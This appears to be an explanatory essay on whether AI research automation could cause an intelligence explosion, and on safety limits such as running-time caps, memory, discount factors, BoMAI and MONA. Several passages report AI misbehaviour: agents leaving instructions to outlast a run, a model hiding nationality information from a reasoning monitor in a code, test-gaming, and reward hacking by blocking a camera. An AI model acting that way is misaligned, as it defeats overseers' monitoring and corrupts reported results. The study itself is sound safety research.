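In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that r may well be high enough for AI progress to accelerate after full automation. Davidson and Houlden's later estimate of r relies heavily on judgment. They start with 1.4, the number of times training efficiency in computer vision doubled for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes models more capable, and to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy gains on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time.

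Without the last adjustment, r would stay at 1.7, but a lower starting figure could easily put it below 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and give acceleration a probability of about 60 percent. They estimate a 60 percent chance that fully automated research would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

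Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals for two of them extend below 1. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software would take 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

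That result depends on an unusually high λ. A value of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, although people working in parallel normally get in each other's way. With λ at 0.6, the median in Davidson and Houlden's model, and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. It would also require a millionfold improvement in software instead of a few hundredfold, so progress would be more likely to reach some physical limit first.

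### Efficiency and ability

Measuring software by the number of copies also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than he does.

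Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research AI systems can do per unit of computing, on tasks they can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks they can perform at all. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both, because the tasks left to humans limit the overall pace if capability doesn't improve, and a fixed stock of computers has to spread its work over more and more tasks if efficiency doesn't.

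In this model, the tasks left to humans set a ceiling on research output even if AI labour is unlimited. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the ceiling is

output with humans alone × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times the human-only output if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do nine tenths. The ceiling is higher than Amdahl's law would give because the researchers can all move to the tasks that AI can't do.

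Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the smaller one determines the outcome. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random many times, acceleration occurs in 49 percent of the draws. That share is zero in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so better data on it would do the most to settle whether acceleration occurs.

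### Compute, experiments and time

Tadepalli counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out the computing power for their experiments, which may be the greater obstacle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the research group Epoch AI that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

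*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows that the answer depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If researchers can easily make up for missing computing power with more thought, an explosion from software alone looks possible. If they can't, extra AI researchers soon lack the computing power to test their ideas. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could have started it. Whitfill and Wu used past data to estimate how well thinking can replace computing power, but the results were inconclusive.

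Davidson and Houlden assume an intermediate case in which AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but with computing power fixed, research becomes only about 15 times as fast under their formula. They use a more cautious median of 8 times.

According to Chan and colleagues, the crucial unknown is whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible. The compute bottleneck is weaker if researchers can predict from small experiments what will work at large scale. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that some new methods seem to help mainly at large scale. In that case, better software would bring little improvement until someone bought more computers, and past estimates of r would be too high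 because they come from years of rapid hardware growth.

Experiments and training also take time, and a large training run can last three months or more. If each new generation of AI were twice as good as the last and took three months to train, software could improve at most 16-fold a year, however skilled the researchers were. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes how growth might speed up while automation shortens each round of improvement, settle at a steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and then level off. Further training an existing model could avoid some of the wait.

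### How much research AI does now

The available figures have risen quickly, but nearly all of them come from the companies that sell the systems, including all four in the table.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's approved code written by AI | low single digits (January 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic's AI research work led by Claude under high-level human supervision | about 1% (early 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
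| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 50% (2025 models) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI | near $0 (February 2026) | about $600 (August 2026) |

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the field advances. If the 26 percent were a share of tasks in Tadepalli's sense, unlimited AI labour could multiply research output by at most 2.2. But Claude also helps with tasks that humans lead, so its total contribution could be larger.

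Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether this help is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. On past data, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so one doubling of effort buys one doubling of efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, the 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which requires about 15 percent more effort per point. (This figure has no connection to the 15 percent in the table of growth rates.)

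The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic staff have since estimated in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is about 9 percent per point, and the survey probably overstates the benefit. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the feedback loop appears to be getting stronger.

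The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. According to one cited estimate, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. In the same formula, this would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent from Anthropic's survey. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the formula assumes, the threshold is higher than 15 percent. Both adjustments concern how quickly efficiency grows in response to research, which is the most important unknown in Tadepalli's simulations.

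Newer claims come with examples but no measured rate. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, transcribed parts of the video that Anthropic showed to prospective investors in November 2026. In it, the company says that moving its software to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, and that its model Mythos got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. The company also predicts that Claude, entirely by itself, will find ways to reduce the cost of training. A company selling shares has an interest in making such claims, and adapting existing software to a new chip has an unusually clear test of success.

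### Which ban would bind

Banning AI systems from modifying themselves would probably do little to slow AI progress as a whole. A lab could keep every released model frozen, give it no access to its own scaffold, and still have it write the training code for its successor. The ban could hinder a single product more, for example if an agent had to adapt its tools to an unusual task and no outside developer was available. But it also gives the lab a fixed system to test, so it may be worthwhile even if it barely slows development.

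A ban on AI systems doing AI research would be much more restrictive than a ban on self-modification, because it would also stop other systems from designing the successor. If the survey figures are roughly right, researchers at leading labs would lose about 30 to 75 percent of their current productivity, and the loss would grow as AI took over more of the work. The loss doesn't depend on r being above 1. In Davidson and Houlden's model, full automation makes software progress several times faster at first even if r is 0.7, and the ban would prevent that initial gain. The value of r determines whether the gain then grows or fades.

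The wider ban is also much harder to define and enforce. People have long used software tools to design AI, so a regulator would have to decide whether the ban covered a coding assistant, an automatic search for better settings or only an agent that ran whole experiments. A lab that obeyed the ban would risk falling behind one that didn't, as Christiano argued.

A narrower ban might leave a good substitute. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, suggests that a lab worried about recursive improvement should let everyone else use the top-ranked model but not use it for its own frontier research. (Anthropic did nearly the reverse in June 2026, when it limited Fable 5's help to outsiders building frontier models, a policy it soon walked back.) Howard opposes slowing AI down, and claims only that his rule would stop the frontier from advancing. But the lab could use its second-best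 model. Claude Opus 4.8 is only one ECI point ahead of Opus 4.7, so at 9 percent per point, going back one version would reduce the lab's research productivity by less than a tenth. Other labs could also use the top model to overtake the lab.

In his reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky suggests a different limit, under which AI systems could do research but a lab could adopt only the changes that people understand. Like other rules that require human approval, this would slow a lab only slightly while AI systems produced a few ideas a week, but it would remove most of the extra speed of automated research once they produced thousands.

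## Limits on running time, memory and planning horizon

Developers limit how long an AI system runs, what it carries over into the next run, and how far ahead it plans. People who talk about an AI's "lifespan" tend to treat these three limits as one, but they can vary separately. For example, a thermostat may run for twenty years without planning anything, while a chess program may plan twenty moves ahead and keep nothing from one game to the next.

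A time limit caps how much an assistant can do in one run but has no effect on how far ahead it plans, and this matters for safety as well as ability. Suppose the shop's scaffold stops its assistant after ten minutes, but the assistant's score depends on the shop's sales over the next year. The assistant can still raise its score by arranging things that outlast the run, for example by leaving instructions for later copies wherever it can write.

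### Thinking time

More thinking time usually helps a model, but each further increase helps less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows this pattern for one fixed model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a successor to the coloured-grid puzzles that Akyürek and colleagues used. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must learn by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning.

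The score doesn't give the share of games solved. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, a level earns

(human actions / AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels carry more weight. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the model needs 20, it gets 25 percent for that level. Thinking doesn't count as an action.

Astra has an effort setting that controls how much it reasons before it acts. With the scaffold ARC Prize gives every model, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low effort, 38.6 at medium, 54.8 at high, 59.3 at extra high and 62.7 at the maximum. The gains shrank with each step, from 21.1 points to 3.4. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this kind of levelling off as typical of reasoning models.

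Astra's score with no reasoning effort doesn't fit the curve. It was 35.2 percent, twice its score at low effort. A little reasoning may be worse than none in these games, but ARC Prize bases each result on a single run, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

The test cost about $48,000 at medium effort and about $26,000 at maximum effort, where the model did more thinking per action. This is probably because a model that plans better needs fewer actions and therefore fewer calls. A developer who limits thinking per step to save money could end up paying more for the whole job.

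The effort setting works through the model's training rather than a hard-coded restriction. A hard-coded restriction, such as a scaffold that cuts the model off after a fixed number of tokens, could do more damage, because a model interrupted while reasoning may have no answer to give. Knowing the limit in advance helps, because an agent that expects to stop after 40 steps can hand in a partial result at step 39.

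How much a cap on run length matters also depends on how the task is scored. The Decoder reports that the organisers planned to stop agents at five times the human count. If that count refers to actions, an agent that exceeded the limit would have scored less than 4 percent for the level anyway, because (1/5)² is 0.04. It would lose more by never reaching the later levels.

### What a scaffold keeps between actions

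A model can run for a long time without retaining its earlier reasoning. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's scaffold in July 2026 discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans that had led to the moves. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, spent a long time on each action because it had to work out the game again.

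OpenAI changed both settings in its own scaffold. It kept the reasoning, and when a conversation grew too long, it summarised the conversation instead of dropping old messages, a method called compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

ARC Prize tested Astra both ways in September, on unpublished games. Its Standard harness (or scaffold) carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's context management, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. The scores are in percent.

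| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |

The two figures that most reports quote, 62.7 and 99.9, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, removing the memory limit adds between 36 and 81 points. On the cases Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49 percent fewer tokens.

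Thinking and memory partly substitute for each other here. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45.2 points with the Standard harness but only 0.6 with the adapter. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to spend thinking time redoing it. However, the adapter scores are so close to 100 that extra thinking couldn't have added much.

The comparison doesn't separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction, because the adapter turns on both. In the first row, with no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still adds 61.5 points, so retained reasoning is probably not the whole explanation.

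The comparison also does not measure how much a lack of memory limits models in general. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness both takes information away from Astra and puts it in a situation unlike its training. A model trained to rely on its own notes might lose much less. Sol gained 25 points from similar changes, but it is also an OpenAI model.

Comparing models' scores across different harnesses is a common mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9 percent circulated beside Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the official scaffold. On that scaffold, Astra scored 62.7 percent. ARC Prize prefers a minimal scaffold for this reason. According to The Decoder, the foundation responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that a standard approach without provider-specific settings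 keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

A scaffold can also contain human knowledge of the task, in which case a higher score is weak evidence about memory. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game with a hand-made scaffold and 0 percent on an unfamiliar game. Retained reasoning and compaction contain nothing about any particular game, so this objection doesn't apply to Astra's adapter score. But both harnesses keep or drop information within a single game, so neither result shows what Astra would gain by remembering one game while playing the next.

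### Generations of short-lived agents

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 steps of experience. One agent could use all of it, or five agents could use 200 steps each, one after another. If nothing passes between the five, the last does no better than the first. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, studied what happens when each agent can watch its predecessor. They asked whether

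score of generation G after T steps of its own > score of a single learner after G × T steps.

The experiments used three small tasks. In the first, the agent has to learn a sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each wrong guess. In the second, it has to visit goals in an unknown order on a seven-by-seven grid, seeing only the nine cells in front of it. In the third, a travelling-salesperson problem, it looks for a short route through a set of cities without knowing where all of them are.

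In one version of the experiment, the agents' weights are frozen and each generation starts with an empty internal memory. Each new agent gets several trials at the task. It can see the best agent of the previous generation at every step of the first trial and less often in each later trial, until it does the last one alone. With five trials, the previous agent would be visible at 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0 percent of steps. The best new agent then becomes the one the next generation observes. In the other version, each generation trains a new network from random weights while the trained predecessor acts nearby.

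On every task, the generations did better than a single agent with the same total experience. No files passed from one generation to the next. The agents received no reward for imitation itself, but they watched because it helped them score.

For the frozen-weights version, Cook and colleagues had trained the agents alongside a demonstrator that knew the answer but sometimes made mistakes. This taught the agents to copy selectively and to explore as well. If they had only copied, each generation would have stayed at the level of the last.

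The version with new networks resembles the resets that Nikishin and colleagues used, except that the new network learns from its predecessor's behaviour instead of a replay buffer. Escaping early habits may explain part of the advantage. Selection may also contribute, since each generation contained several agents and the frozen-weights version passed on only the best one. The tasks were also very simple, and a single learner might not fall behind on tasks where early habits do less harm.

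A cap on run length can thus be harmless, or even helpful, as long as some knowledge carries over from one run to the next. The same result should concern developers who wipe an agent's memory as a safety measure, because knowledge can still build up across runs if new copies can watch older copies work or read what they have produced.

### The discount factor

Designers usually set an agent's planning horizon with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

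r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. A reward of 100 due in 50 steps is worth 100 × 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5, now if γ is 0.99. If γ is 0.9, it is worth only 0.5, so the agent would rather have a reward of 1 at once.

A reward of 1 at every step forever, discounted by γ per step, adds up to 1/(1 − γ). This sum, called the effective horizon, roughly measures how many steps the agent takes into account. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 10 steps when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0, only the present reward counts.

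A short horizon rules out plans whose benefits come late, such as spending an hour writing a program that saves a minute a day. If the agent knows how its actions affect the world, a longer horizon should give better results whenever late rewards matter. But an agent that has to estimate these effects from data can plan better with a shorter horizon, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015).

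Their agent observes each action n times in each state, estimates how likely it is to lead to each other state, and then plans as if the estimates were correct. The score uses a long effective horizon H*, but the agent may plan with a shorter one, H. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss compared with perfect planning is at most about

(H* − H) + c × H² / √n,

where c depends mainly on the size of the problem. The term in the first brackets covers the later rewards that the short-sighted plan ignores. The other term covers errors in the estimates, which accumulate as the plan reaches further ahead.

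The bound is lowest when H is √n/(2c), provided that this is no more than H*. Four times as much data therefore doubles the best horizon. With an invented value of 5 for c and an H* of 100, the formula gives these results:

| Observations of each action in each state | Best effective horizon (steps) | Corresponding γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.99 |

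These amounts of data are far too pessimistic. In the first row, the formula guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 95 of a possible 100. The formula is more useful for showing the direction of the effect, which agrees with simulations by Jiang and colleagues on small, randomly generated problems. With little data, the best γ for planning was lower than the γ used for scoring, and it rose as the data increased.

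The cause is overfitting. If γ is 0, the best plan depends only on immediate rewards, so errors about where actions lead cannot change it. As γ rises, more plans could be the best under some set of estimates, and the agent may pick one that looks good only because of an error in those estimates. Restricting the horizon therefore limits complexity, much as the capacity cap that Wang and colleagues propose does for self-modifying systems. Lengthening the horizon without adding data can lower the score, even though it makes better plans available.

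### An agent that would change its own discounting

A discount factor is part of the agent's objective, so an agent that can rewrite itself might leave it unchanged, depending on the shape of the discount function.

The formula above is exponential because each further step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same γ. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward due in t days is worth its full amount divided by 1 + kt, so its value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Experiments suggest that people discount roughly this way.

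Take an agent with k = 1 that must choose between a reward of 60 on day 10 and a reward of 100 on day 11.

| | 60 on day 10 | 100 on day 11 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, judged on day 0 | 60/11 = 5.5 | 100/12 = 8.3 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic, judged on day 10 | 60 | 100/2 = 50 | 60 |
| Exponential (γ = 0.9), judged on day 0 | 20.9 | 31.4 | 100 |
| Exponential (γ = 0.9), judged on day 10 | 60 | 90 | 100 |

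On day 0, the hyperbolic agent can predict that it will take the smaller reward when the time comes. By its present standard, that is a mistake worth 2.9 units, so the agent has a reason to prevent it by changing how its later self discounts. The best change would fix today's weights to calendar dates. Day 11 would then keep its weight of 11/12 relative to day 10, instead of dropping to a half. Since the ratio between consecutive days' weights gets closer to 1 for later dates, the modified agent would become more patient over time.

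The exponential agent has no such reason. Waiting ten days multiplies the values of both rewards by the same number, so their order never changes. With a γ of 0.5, the agent would take the 60, but it would make that choice on day 0 as well as on day 10.

A rolling window, such as "count only the next ten days", is inconsistent in the same way as hyperbolic discounting. A reward on day 11 counts for nothing on day 0 but counts in full on day 1. On day 0, the agent would gain by stopping its later self from working towards that reward. An episode with a fixed end avoids this problem because the same rewards count throughout.

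Exponential discounting removes only the agent's own motive for changing its horizon. The people who run the agent may still replace it with a more patient one because that one does better work.

### A boxed agent that values only the current episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) use a fixed episode as a safety measure in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They worry that a very capable agent trained to maximise reward would try to gain control of the reward and of any people who might interfere. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is meant to make this pointless.

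BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends. The argument for safety has four steps:

- BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.
- It can't affect the world outside until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
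- By then, the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
- Affecting the outside world therefore can't raise the reward that BoMAI is maximising.

The argument depends on both the box and the short horizon. Without the box, the agent could act on the outside world during the episode. If it were boxed but had a long horizon, it could persuade the operator to do something outside that would bring reward in later episodes. BoMAI has no limit on memory and learns from everything that happened in earlier episodes.

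The proof that BoMAI is capable uses a human mentor, who is not the operator. At the start of each episode, BoMAI estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor choose all the actions. It hands over the episode with a probability proportional to that estimate, up to a maximum of 1. Because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, the amount it can learn is limited, and the probability falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, since no human comes close to learning everything their observations imply.

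This result assumes that BoMAI's initial hypotheses include the true description of the world and the mentor's way of choosing actions. A designer could meet this assumption by including every computable hypothesis, but BoMAI would then have to simulate the whole world many times over. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run it, but they hope the design will carry over to practical systems.

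Safety also requires that the room keep information in while the door is closed, and that BoMAI believe outside events don't affect its reward. It might not believe this, because a false hypothesis in which some outside event raises the reward could fit the past episodes just as well as the truth. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) address this in the journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, by giving BoMAI a prior that limits how much information a hypothesis may store. Keeping track of irrelevant outside events should take extra storage, so the false hypotheses should get less weight. The proof relies on a formal assumption about this, which they test empirically but don't prove.

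The safety result holds only in the limit of many episodes, so it doesn't cover BoMAI's behavior in its first hundred. It also applies only to power outside the room. Inside the room, the agent still benefits from impressing the operator, whether or not its work is good.

The restriction is most limiting for work whose value takes a long time to appear. Cohen and colleagues imagine BoMAI proposing groundbreaking cancer research. The operator has to enter the reward before leaving the room, so they can't wait for the clinical trial and must judge whether the proposal looks promising. BoMAI can plan for results years away only to the extent that the operator rewards it for doing so.

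### Approval in place of outcomes

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turn that kind of judgement into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps to work.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high total reward over the whole episode. MONA considers one step at a time and maximises

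immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. This amounts to setting γ to 0 and letting the overseer supply the foresight. The approval may come from a person, another model or even a lengthy research project, but it must not depend on what actually happened after the action.

In one of their tests, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming task and then writes a program to pass them. For a task such as checking whether a number is prime, it could choose only the test numbers 4, 6, 8 and 9. All the tests would be correct, and a program that always answers "no" would pass. Some invented rewards show how the two training methods treat this trick:

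| | Varied tests | Tests with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later reward for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Total under ordinary training | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Overseer's approval of the tests | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Total for the test-writing step under MONA | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick, because MONA would give the model no reason to prefer the easy tests if both sets got the same approval. But if the overseer waited to see how well the program did before giving approval, the easy tests would earn more of it, and the model would again have a reason to prefer them. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed in experiments that hacking can reappear when approval depends on outcomes.

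In the MONA experiment, ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests. The measured reward was high, but the model's programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote much better programs. The researchers checked this pattern over ten training runs with each method.

Whether removing the limit helps therefore depends on the measure used. Going back from MONA to ordinary training raises the training reward but lowers the quality of the programs, so a developer who looked only at the reward would conclude that the short horizon was holding the model back.

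In one of the two other tests, a language model reviews loan applications while a monitor checks its written reasoning for any mention of the applicant's nationality, which helps predict repayment. Ordinary training taught the model to pass the information to its final decision in a hidden code. In the other test, a much simpler agent moves blocks on a grid and should deliver only one, but ordinary training led it to block the camera's view and then score twice. MONA prevented the hack in both tests. Overseers with better foresight produced better policies, though even noisy approval could work well.

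Both tests with language models had two steps per episode, and only the grid test had longer episodes. The experiments show that the mechanism works where the researchers had planted a hack for the agent to find. They are weaker evidence about an agent that takes hundreds of steps in an environment where nobody knows what the hacks are.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. It also doesn't remove the agent's ability to plan. Language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, and an agent trained one step at a time may still follow long strategies that it picked up elsewhere. The one-step rule is hard-coded only in the training process, so any short-sightedness in the finished agent is learned.

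MONA makes an agent less capable when the overseer fails to recognise a good strategy. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Go match in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. An overseer would have given that move little approval, so training with MONA would have given an agent no incentive to play it.

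In Go, this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly, so the reward matches what people want. When the reward only roughly measures what people want, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and the overseer often can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought could do only limited harm. They proposed it for systems with strongly superhuman abilities, where an undetected hack could do more harm than missing a brilliant move.

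## Limits on tools and actions

Under MONA, an overseer judges each step that an agent takes in training. A stricter design only lets the system recommend actions, and a person decides whether to carry them out. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that AI should stay a tool of this kind. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, was working on how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90 percent, even if a hundred experts had checked its goals.

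### Karnofsky's tool AI

A tool AI and an agent AI both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely results and some good alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, change or ignore.

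If a program calculates and acts in separate steps, its developer can leave out the code for acting. IBM's Watson gave its answers aloud on the quiz show Jeopardy!, but it could have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores instead. Holden Karnofsky thought this separation is probably always possible in an intelligent system, though he wasn't highly confident. Today's language-model agents fit his description well, because the model only produces text, and the software around it, called the scaffold, either displays that text or runs it as a command.

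Karnofsky distinguishes a tool from an Oracle AI, which he describes as an agent in a box, with its own goals. A tool has no goals, so he sees no reason to expect it to mislead anyone. A tool could also show people what a set of goals would lead to before they built an agent with them.

He also answers the objection that a tool would have to act to collect data. It could work with the data it has, take a few safe actions such as querying a search engine, and otherwise explain what data it needs and why. People could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once experience had shown those requests to be safe.

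Even Google Maps may not be a pure tool. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that its routes affect traffic, that drivers' phones report the resulting traffic back, and that Google presumably tests different versions of the app on users to increase usage. The software, the company and the drivers try things, measure what happens and adjust, much as an agent does. Restricting the software to displaying routes keeps it from steering a car but doesn't stop this feedback loop.

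### Gwern's reply

Gwern argues that agents are worth more than tools that only give advice because people want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and a self-driving car gets them there without the work of driving. Even a system that only makes recommendations can gain from planning like an agent. YouTube used to predict which video a user would watch next, then switched to reinforcement learning that also accounted for the later effects of each recommendation. The lead author called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

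Gwern's less obvious claim is that freedom to act also makes a system better at answering questions. He uses "action" to mean any choice a system makes about its inputs, computation or training.

| Level of action | Example | Does a display-only rule forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Within one computation | The network spends more computation on the harder parts of a problem | No |
| Training | A program chooses how large each weight update should be | No |
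| Choice of data | The system asks for the correct label of the picture it is least sure about | Only if it collects the data itself |
| Design of the network | A search program tries out different architectures | No |
| Interaction with an environment | AlphaGo improves by playing against itself | Not in a simulation |

A system that can choose its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which an alloy turns brittle, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If the test temperatures are random, it needs roughly 1,000 tests. If it chooses each temperature, it can start at 500 and halve the remaining range with every test, so ten tests are enough. In general, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε random tests but only about log(1/ε) chosen ones.

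Learning by acting also fills gaps in human data. A Go program that has only studied human games may respond badly to a strategy so poor that no human in its data ever played it. AlphaGo reached professional level by studying human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

As the table shows, however, a display-only rule forbids few of these choices. AlphaGo could play itself millions of times and still only display its next move to a human player. The alloy system could print "test 500 degrees next" and let a technician run each of the ten tests. The rule limits a system only when it needs results from the outside world faster than people can fetch them. Gwern also accepts that the extra freedom makes systems harder to build and can make training much more expensive.

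Another argument is that agency contributes little to a system's intelligence. A language model gets most of its ability from learning to predict the next token of stored text, without taking any actions in the world. By a rough estimate, this stage took 99.9 percent of the computing for the chatbots of early 2023, and turning the predictor into a useful assistant took the rest. Learning as much by acting would be impractical, because trillions of training steps would take too long if each one had to wait for a result. On this view, agents are still useful and people will build them, but agency is only a small addition to a predictor that many agents with different goals could share.

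Even a layer that takes a thousandth of the computing can determine whether the system can do a task. Developers have since put more of their computing into reinforcement learning. A thin layer also takes little computing to add, so anyone who has the predictor can turn a tool into an agent.

### What a tool is worth in training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, offer a way to compare the two contributions. They ask how much more training a model would need to do as well without a tool as it does with one. The calculation has four steps:

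- Measure the score p of a model trained with an amount of computing C, without the tool.
- Measure the score p* of the same model with the tool.
- Estimate the amount C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the tool.
- Divide C′ by C to get the compute-equivalent gain.

If each doubling of training compute adds d points to the score and the tool adds g points, the compute-equivalent gain is 2^(g/d). Suppose a calculator adds 15 points on a maths test. If doubling the training compute adds 5 points, the calculator helps as much as 8 times the training compute would. If doubling adds only 2 points, it helps as much as about 180 times the compute. A high figure can therefore mean that the tool is very good or that extra training does little to raise the score.

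Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers, so they could often give only a lower bound on how much extra training compute would match an improvement. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that can use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and no tools, on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

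| What the model gains | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools (Toolformer) | Facts, maths and dates | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
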